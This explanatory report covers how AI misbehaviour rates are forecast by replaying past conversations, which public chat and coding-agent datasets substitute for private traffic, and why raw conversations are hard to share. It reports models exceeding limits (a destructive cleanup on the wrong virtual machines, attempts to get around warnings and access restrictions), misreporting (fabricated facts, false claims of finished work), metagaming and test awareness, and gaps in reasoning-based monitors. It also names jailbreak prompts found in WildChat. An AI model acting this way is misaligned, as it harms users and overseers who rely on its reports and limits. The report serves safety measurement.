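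Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. But any method that gets the rough size of each rate right will produce a high correlation, because some faults are far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it remarked in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 both for simulation and for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

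The registered test, which was more demanding, scored a forecast rate *p* by −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)), where *K* is the number of real replies with the fault and *N* is the number examined. A lower score means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. Simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that simulation is more accurate overall (p-value = 0.66).

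That average depends heavily on common faults, because they contribute the largest scores. If fabricated facts were excluded, simulation would have done better. The result is better evidence that the two methods performed similarly than that simulation was worse.

Simulation did best in categories whose rates changed. It had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. When a rate changes little, the previous rate is a good forecast, and simulation only adds its own errors. Developers learn which rates changed only after the release, so they cannot use this pattern to choose a method in advance.

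Simulation estimated the rate more accurately than the hard prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce about 12 cases of calculator hacking in 700,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, or about 246 cases, which is about 21 times the forecast. The forecast was also for a drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the real rate more than tripled.

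There are two places where such an error can arise. The prefixes may be out of date, because people ask a new model for different things. Or the replay environment may differ from the real product, for example in how its tools respond. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay prefixes from its own conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)]

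The terms in the left-hand bracket share the same model and source of prefixes, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the replay environment. The terms in the right-hand bracket share the same model and environment and differ only in their prefixes.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Old prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error in the calculator hacking forecast, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The two ratios can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic.

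It makes sense that the environment caused the largest errors. People's requests probably change little in the few months between two similar models. But a model can only misuse a browser if the replay includes one, and small differences in how the tool behaves could change how often the model misuses it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was simply that they had generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

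The age of the prefixes still matters for ordinary errors. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent weeks might have worked better. They could not be sure, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks.

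### Finding faults that nobody has listed

Graders count only the faults that researchers have described to them. To find others, OpenAI runs an automated audit of the simulated replies. So far, calculator hacking is the only such fault the audit has found in ChatGPT traffic. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when researchers later simulated that model's release. This is encouraging, but the fault was fairly common and the test was retrospective.

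An audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. If the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, as the researchers assumed, then it would very probably have caught any fault that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Rediscovering one fault is only weak evidence that the audit is this sensitive.

OpenAI tested a similar ability in the monitor that checks its employees' coding sessions. It rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. To simulate misbehaviour that nobody had thought of yet, the researchers removed the description of one kind at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers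 mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss a serious new fault even after the monitor had flagged it.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each conversation as real use or evaluation. They searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's behaviour.

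Metagaming is the broadest of these signs. OpenAI explains that a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even if it does not believe it is being tested. Manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, so it also occurs in ordinary use.

| Material | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
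|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking, or exploiting how a task is scored | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

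The detector relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified often came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations contain the same mixture, which explains why the first two rows are so similar.

Similar rates do not prove that a model cannot tell replayed conversations from real ones, because the detector judged each conversation alone instead of picking the real one from a pair. If replay left a subtle trace that does not look like a test, the detector could still have classified both kinds of conversation as real use at similar rates. The researchers did make the paired comparison for agents that use tools.

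### Replaying tasks that use tools

Replay is hardest when the result of an action depends on something outside the conversation. Suppose an engineer asked an agent in March to remove old files from a project. By June the files are gone and other people have changed the code, so the same command gives a different result. Giving the unreleased model access to live systems would not solve this, and it could cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict.

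OpenAI's solution is tool simulation, in which a second model writes the response that each tool would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model four resources:

- the record of the original task, including any errors, so that the same command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where commands could run
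- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The original tool errors are worth reproducing because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The record is less useful when the new model runs commands that the old one didn't, because the record doesn't include their output.

To check realism, the researchers showed a judge model the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

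The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the 49.5% figure shows that the simulator could fool this particular judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both wrote the replays and judged them, the replays won 42% of the time. The judge therefore identified the real continuation in 58% of pairs. It may have relied on unrealistic tool responses, or merely on signs that a different model had written the continuation.

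Forecasting depends more on whether the simulation produces the right misbehaviour rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates were close to those in the real sessions, roughly within the margin of error. This is stronger evidence for the method than the judge's choices, but it does not test the harder case where a new model acts differently from the old one.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

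OpenAI reported results from this method before the June paper, under the name "representative prompts". In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. By July it was using an improved version for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable public model.

For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each reply to prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic, then compared the two models' simulated failure rates. If the replay environment hides half of all cases for both models, both rates are too low but their ratio is still right. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so up to one comparison in ten would look like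 a real change even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI did not check the accuracy of its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation so much that the new measurements were not comparable with the old forecasts. A developer that wants to be accountable for its forecasts needs to keep the old graders and software running until it has measured the outcome, even after it has built better ones.

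The company also simulated how its own employees would use GPT-5.6 Sol for coding. The model took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and an increase of similar size appeared when employees' real sessions were monitored. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI released the model on the grounds that such behaviour was still rare, and advised people to supervise it on long coding tasks.

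The forecast for its successor was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from employees. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but evaluation awareness could explain some of it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

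OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI considers the judge's choices better evidence of realism, since several models had produced the original sessions. The judge chose Astra's replays in 42.6% of those comparisons. However, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure does not show what Astra itself could detect.

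### Limits of the method

Astra also shows how much the forecasts depend on readable reasoning. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is often shorter and less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor could therefore have missed some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the drop in flags. But other tests suggest a real improvement. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

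Some faults are defined in a way that can make their measured rates misleading. For example, OpenAI's graders count a fabricated fact only when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a later model stopped writing this in its reasoning, its measured rate would fall even if it misled people just as often.

Removing personal details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this step had caused false positives for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 forecasts. The company has not explained how, but the grader may have flagged names or dates in the replies as fabricated because the software had deleted them from the users' messages. Running the same grader after release does not remove such errors, so the forecast and the rate measured after release can agree closely and both be wrong.

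Each simulation covers a single reply, in which the candidate continues a conversation that another model began. The candidate might have handled the earlier messages differently, and the user might then have asked for something else. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. It is also reassuring that switching to prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations, which include its effect on users, changed the rates by no more than about 2.5×. Both findings come from chat, and an agent that works for hours has far more opportunity to depart from the original record.

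Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. The four GPT-5 models were similar enough that past requests resembled later ones. If a new model can run a business's accounts and earlier models could not, hardly any of the prefixes will contain a request to do so. The same applies to new tools, and to failures so rare that even a million prefixes would probably contain none. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for this, but that works only if the old traffic contains situations that could provoke the failure. For other failures, developers still need deliberately designed tests.

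Only a developer can carry out all five steps, because the steps require recent private conversations, the unreleased model and, for many faults, its full reasoning. Outside researchers can replay public conversations from WildChat with any model they can access, but their forecasts are less accurate.

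## What public conversation datasets contain and how well they replace private traffic

Researchers outside AI companies can read millions of real conversations in public datasets. Some groups built these datasets by running a free chat service and publishing what visitors wrote. Others gathered conversations that users had posted online, or the logs of coding agents working on public software projects. Each method captures different users and requests, so a dataset that suits one safety question can be misleading for another.

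### The main chat datasets

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from a free website that the researchers ran between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with a single model, compare two models of their choice, or put a question to two anonymous models picked at random. The site offered 25 models, and its visitors came from 210,479 IP addresses, a rough indication of how many people used it. Nearly half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B because it was the default model. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2.

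Visitors needed no account, and they consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use. Each record gives the model's name, the language and the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier for every message. But *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals, points out that the release has no timestamps or user identifiers. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a hundred similar jailbreaks came from a hundred people or from one.

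Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through two web pages on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before chatting, visitors had to accept a data collection agreement and confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. The first release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses and covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024. About three quarters of the conversations are with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, so an apparent change in users' behaviour during those months could be due to the change of model.

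WildChat's records include the time, the country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address. The hash is a code that hides the address but stays the same each time that address appears. Researchers can use it to link conversations that probably came from one person, although people can share an address or change it.

The Allen Institute for AI has since released a larger version of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M. It runs to the end of July 2025 and adds newer models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o1, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). The public version has 3,199,860 conversations, not 4.8 million, because the publishers held back 1.54 million that a filter had flagged as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the public conversations, and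 that 758,979 of the public conversations also appear in the first release. Anyone who combines the two releases needs to remove these duplicates.

*WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) also enlarges WildChat, adding replies from more than 50 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to the existing prompts. This helps with comparing models but adds no new users or requests.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations without running a chat service. It searched the Internet Archive for the public links that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity can create to share a conversation. An ethics board approved the project, but the users had only chosen to share a link, not to take part in research.

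Unlike plain transcripts, ShareChat's Claude and Grok conversations can include the reasoning shown to the user, and its Grok and Perplexity conversations can include the web pages that the model cited. ChatGPT supplies 72% of the conversations, and only 946 come from Claude. The dataset's contents change between versions, so a study should state which version it used. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a copy downloaded in August 2026, which had 129,584 conversations after filtering by language.

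| Dataset | Conversations | Dates | Models | Consent | Main metadata | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April–August 2023 | 25, nearly half Vicuna-13B | Site's terms of use | Model, language, moderation results | Free download; unsafe content included |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | April 2023–April 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Two-step opt-in | Time, country and state, hashed IP address | AI2 ImpACT licence |
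| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3,199,860 | April 2023–July 2025 | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini | Opt-in | Time, hashed IP address, location | ODC-By, an open licence that requires attribution |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023–October 2025 | Models behind five products | User published a link | Depends on the product | CC BY-NC 4.0, for research only |

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) notes that researchers had to accept terms of use before downloading WildChat or the Chatbot Arena data, though both were free. ShareLM combines chats that people donate through a browser plugin with existing datasets, including WildChat, in a collection of over 2.3 million conversations. The AI Observatory has pooled a smaller set in a similar way.

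### Logs of coding agents

Chat datasets contain little agentic use, but in 2026 several groups published records of coding agents. They could do this because many developers keep their projects in public repositories (collections of code and its history) on GitHub.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who have installed Entire.io, a tool that saves an agent's logs alongside the code. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 2 million tool calls. More than 6,600 sessions include reasoning traces. About 69% of the data come from Claude Code.

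Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These are not misbehaviour rates, since many of the objections may have been about small things. The most common type of user was what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details. A safety researcher can still use the objections to decide where to look for more serious faults, such as an agent doing something its user had forbidden.

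A model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. But some failures may be missing from the dataset, because developers who give up on a session may not save it. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing and would have been rated zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

*AgentLogs* (2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories, whatever their outcome, including sessions that ended in an error or produced code that nobody accepted. GitHub shows the logs of cloud-based agents on a public page for each public repository, so developers did not have to install anything or opt in. The dataset gives outsiders far more material on what agents do when a task goes wrong, but it covers only agents that run in GitHub's cloud.

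Other agent datasets leave out some of what happened. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, from five coding agents. A pull request shows what the agent submitted but not the commands it ran. If an agent read a password file and then wrote good code, the pull request would look normal. TraceLab contains logs from agents on developers' own computers, but its creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output before publication.

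Researchers have begun to use full logs to study failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from an early version of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported using a tool called SpecStory. All these datasets are about programming, mostly on public projects, so they are poor evidence about agents that manage someone's email or a company's accounts.

### What safety researchers have used the datasets for

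The first safety studies using these datasets examined models that have since been retired, but the studies' methods are still useful. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that others could study them. OpenAI's classifier flagged content in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the dataset.

The team used some of the flagged messages to train a moderation model. They took the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of five categories, such as hate and self-harm, and added 1,000 ordinary messages and 3,000 conversations from another source. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each message's label, and the team trained a small version of Vicuna to produce such explanations. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a filter finds every violation and raises no false alarms. The trained model scored 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71 and well above the 0.36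 of OpenAI's own classifier. But the team had built the test from harmful messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had missed, which put that classifier at a disadvantage, so the scores don't show which filter would work best on ordinary traffic.

Zheng and colleagues also built a test from jailbreak attempts. They picked five from conversations with each of ten models and gave all 50 to several models. OpenAI's classifier flagged 16% of Llama 2's replies, 18% of Claude 2's, 34% of GPT-4's and 74% of those from Alpaca, an open model without safety training. The difference between Llama 2 and Claude 2 is only one reply out of 50.

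Comparing the safety of models fairly depends on giving them the same prompts, because different models can attract different users. In the original LMSYS conversations, the classifier flagged a reply from Vicuna-33B in 21.6% of conversations and from the smaller Vicuna-13B in 2.7%. But users also sent flagged messages in 22.8% of the conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3.2% for Vicuna-13B. People who wanted forbidden content had evidently gone to the larger model, so most of the difference in flagged replies probably comes from the users.

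In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that many users had copied jailbreak prompts word for word from the internet, and they counted uses of the seven most prominent. "Narotica" was used 3,903 times, but by only 211 people, so counting attempts alone would make its use look more widespread than it was. "Do Anything Now" had more users, 531, but drew a toxic reply only 15.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for Narotica.

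WildChat's timestamps also allowed the team to track toxicity over time. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which the team attributes mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models on 27 June. Outsiders can rarely see the effect of such an update in ordinary conversations.

Both datasets have supplied prompts for benchmarks. For Arena-Hard-200, Zheng and colleagues had three models rate how well each user prompt would test a model's abilities, and kept 200 prompts that all three had rated at least 9 out of 10. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 conversations from the public release for another benchmark, WildBench. This was sensible, because developers can train on anything public. Zhao and colleagues themselves trained a model on WildChat, and the training data of a current model may well include some of its prompts.

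Some newer studies look for faults in the stored replies. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 WildChat conversations for AI failures. The researchers first removed non-English conversations, immediate refusals, and conversations that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary use, but any rate from the study applies only to the remaining English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

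### How the users and conversations differ from private traffic

Free, anonymous chat pages attract particular kinds of users. Many of WildChat's users probably worked in computing, since they found it on Hugging Face, and others followed links from Reddit. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. LMSYS attracted hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), LMSYS users mostly came to evaluate models, often with odd or badly defined tasks, whereas WildChat users more often had real tasks to complete.

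Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS and compared the results with Claude.ai traffic. They found that WildChat had a large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These requests made up most of a top-level category about digital content and marketing, so the category's title alone would mislead a reader about its contents. In LMSYS, more of the prompts tested what a model could or would do, and Clio titled one large cluster "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both datasets, which is closer to how people used Claude.

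The share of coding in WildChat depends on how researchers count it. The Allen Institute for AI warns that WildChat leans towards technical subjects such as coding. But when Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of a small English sample, 6.7% were mainly about coding and 61.9% about creative or assisted writing. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 18.4% of conversations in an enlarged version of WildChat. The two coding figures are not directly comparable, because a conversation can include code without being mainly about coding, and the datasets cover different years.

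OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in the first WildChat release as toxic, about twice the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues measured in a small sample of LMSYS. Most of the toxic messages in WildChat were sexual. For the public version of WildChat-4.8M, the publishers removed the conversations they considered toxic, about a third of all those they had collected, so estimates from it of how often people ask for sexual content would be far too low.

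Most of the conversations are also short. The average is about 2.0 turns in LMSYS, 2.5 in the first WildChat release and 1.6 in the public WildChat-4.8M. Faults that develop slowly, such as a model coming to agree with a user's delusion, will therefore be rare. ShareChat averages 4.6 turns, though half its conversations have no more than two.

Some WildChat transcripts were not typed by a person. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that WildChat-4.8M has more than 200,000 transcripts of one specific kind, which the researchers nicknamed "Blockman". Their best guess is that someone used the free service to run an online agent. Removing these and the Midjourney requests cut a sample of 27,000 English conversations by 22%.

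*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period, so its analysis stops at the end of August 2024. It also excludes addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. These were 0.17% of the addresses but accounted for about 21% of the conversations. If a misbehaviour rate changes a lot when such addresses are removed, a few heavy users or programs probably produced much of the original figure.

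Repeated prompts distort the data further. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release, and conversations not in English, which left about a million. A filter for repeated phrases then removed 76% of those. This much filtering is useful for training a model on varied examples, but it is too aggressive for estimating how often something happens, because real users also ask the same things repeatedly.

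ShareChat contains conversations that users chose to share, which makes its failure rates hard to interpret. In a sample of conversations scored by a model, Claude was rated as fully meeting 88% of users' requests and Perplexity 67%. Users may share a conversation because the answer was good or because it was absurd, and their reasons may differ between products. Yan and colleagues recommend using ShareChat alongside WildChat, whose users knew from the start that researchers would see what they wrote. When the two datasets disagree, though, the cause can be hard to find. The comparison in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, for example, doesn't separate the effects of collection method, country and model.

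### OpenAI's test of WildChat as a substitute

These differences gave little reason to expect WildChat to predict how often a current model misbehaves. OpenAI could check because it also has the private traffic. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, as in a deployment simulation. They then compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with those in ChatGPT's real traffic.

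Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. With an error of 2.44×, researchers can distinguish a rare fault from a common one, but they can't show that a new model has reduced a fault by a third.

WildChat was also a weak predictor of which of two models would show a given fault less often. Its predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single comparison of this kind is not reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

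*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a blog post published alongside the paper, adds o3 and GPT-5, so its figures differ from the paper's. It tracks 19 kinds of misbehaviour. In the table, "misalignment" excludes disallowed content but covers the other faults, such as false claims about finished work.

| Result with WildChat | Paper: GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Blog post: the same three plus o3 and GPT-5 |
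|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of estimated rates | Average error of 2.44× | 95% of estimates within about 11× |
| Error for misalignment, grader sees reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Error for misalignment, grader does not see reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Telling models apart | Right about the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within each kind of misbehaviour |

The 11× figure shows why a single estimate may be unreliable. Even when forecasts are off by a factor of two or three on average, a few can be off by a factor of ten, and an outsider can't tell which ones.

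WildChat's old prompts revealed at least one fault specific to a recent model. When GPT-5.1 answered them, it misused its browser as a calculator about as often as it had in real traffic. This suggests that old prompts can trigger new faults, as long as those faults don't depend on a new kind of task.

The estimates were much worse for faults related to agentic use. Sheahan and Carroll put six kinds of misbehaviour in this group, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, and report that the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure can't be a simple average of the same errors that average 3.6× in the table, because six values that large would push the overall average far higher. A few very large errors may account for much of it. A separate statistical score also showed significantly worse predictions for this group, so the finding that they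 were worse is more reliable than the figure of 37. The comparison was with ChatGPT, where agentic use is much rarer than in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the results give no grounds for assuming that WildChat can predict how Codex behaves.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so OpenAI also ran the graders without it. The average error rose only a little, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant. The error rose more for some faults, and it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, in which a model doubts its answer but presents it confidently. The reply alone may not reveal those doubts.

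Outsiders' forecasts will probably be somewhat less accurate than these figures suggest. OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as its product. Outsiders who send the prompts through the API may get different instructions, tools and filters, and such mismatches caused the largest errors in OpenAI's own forecasts.

### Ranking models from four companies

One advantage of public prompts is that anyone can give them to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, then asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They gave it no list of faults, because companies differ on what counts as misaligned. A model's score was the share of its replies in which GPT-5.4 found a problem.

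The WildChat ranking closely matched published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented multi-turn conversations. Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to escape human oversight, while WildChat prompts are mostly mundane, and about 3% of the sample was just a greeting. Yet for the 11 models with both scores, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

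Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right. The first is that a model's behaviour in everyday chats may reflect a general tendency that also affects how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, an outsider could learn something about dangerous behaviour from a cheap test with ordinary prompts. The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Both methods would then be measuring roughly the same faults, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for serious misbehaviour alone would help to decide between the two explanations.

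Some of the agreement may arise simply because both methods show models improving over time. Any two measures that favour newer models will rank them similarly. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models because it learned from OpenAI's policies. When the researchers repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better test.

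Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Its users were talking to ChatGPT, and the conversations contain ChatGPT's earlier replies. OpenAI has also checked it only against ChatGPT traffic. Anthropic or Google could find out how well WildChat predicts their own models' behaviour by running the same comparison on their private data.

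### How to choose a dataset

The choice depends mainly on the kind of use a study is about.

| Question | Where to start | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a current model mislead people in ordinary chat? | A random sample of WildChat, with new replies from the model | Errors of 2× to 4× on average, and sometimes 10× |
| Does a new filter catch harmful requests that people really made? | LMSYS-Chat-1M | The requests date from 2023 |
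| How do people's requests change over time? | WildChat-4.8M, up to August 2024 | Automated traffic and uncertain user identities |
| Do a model's cited sources support its answer? | ShareChat's Perplexity and Grok conversations | Users chose which conversations to share |
| What do coding agents do after something goes wrong? | AgentLogs, or SWE-chat for developers' own tools | Public software projects only |

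After picking a dataset, a researcher can proceed as follows.

1. **Decide whether to keep the old replies.** They show what users saw at the time. To measure a current model, replay the conversations with it instead.
2. **Check the fields and filters.** A study of repeat users needs identifiers, which LMSYS lacks. A study of harmful requests should not use a version that has had toxic conversations removed.
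3. **Work out the sample size.** To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, divide 3 by its expected rate. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies needs about 30,000 conversations, and a useful estimate of its rate needs several times more.
4. **Read a few hundred conversations before counting anything.** Templates, greetings and automated traffic are easy to spot by eye. Calculate the rate with and without them, and limit how many conversations one address can contribute.
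5. **Give every model the same prompts.** Otherwise a difference between models may only be a difference between their users.
6. **Repeat the measurement on a second dataset.** If WildChat gives 5 cases per 100,000 replies and ShareChat gives 40, publish both figures and look at which conversations account for the gap.

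## Why raw conversations are hard to share

Researchers would need old public datasets less if developers published a recent sample of their own users' conversations. But deleting names from the sample would not be enough to protect users, because what people write about their lives can also identify them.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose a vet sends this message to an AI system:

> I'm Ruth Calder, a vet in Harrowmere. I found out in March that I have multiple sclerosis, and nobody at work knows. My business partner, Tom Reece, has been drinking in the mornings since his divorce. How do I tell him I have to give up surgery?

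Software that deletes names leaves the job, the town and the illness. If Harrowmere is a small town with three vets, and one adult in 500 has multiple sclerosis, the chance that either of the other two vets has it is about 0.4%, so Ruth is almost certainly the only one who does. A stranger can also work out which of the three she is. The practice's website shows that two of them are partners in the practice, and anyone in town can say which partner is recently divorced, so the other partner must have written the message.

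Deleting more details makes the message safer but less useful. If it described Ruth only as "a professional in a small town who has a chronic illness", she would be hard to find. But a researcher checking whether the model gave sound advice about surgery and multiple sclerosis needs to know her job and illness.

De-identification is a process that a developer applies to a text. It results in anonymisation only if nobody can realistically identify the people in the data. The two words are easy to confuse because some writers also define de-identification by its result. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes it as altering data so that nobody can tie the records to people any longer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, tells organisations in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) not to call data "de-identified"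 if people are still identifiable.

Users can sometimes be identified even after a company removes their names from its data. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cites the case in a court filing as evidence that de-identification cannot guarantee anonymity. Also in 2006, Netflix released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers. Researchers matched some subscribers to public ratings on another website, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office recounts in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* Conversations with AI systems often contain more personal detail than search queries or film ratings.

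### What users revealed in WildChat

The WildChat team ran software to remove personal details from the conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined the personal details that remained. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each IP address, and searched them with a commercial Microsoft tool that looks for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. They also used GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and by sensitive topic.

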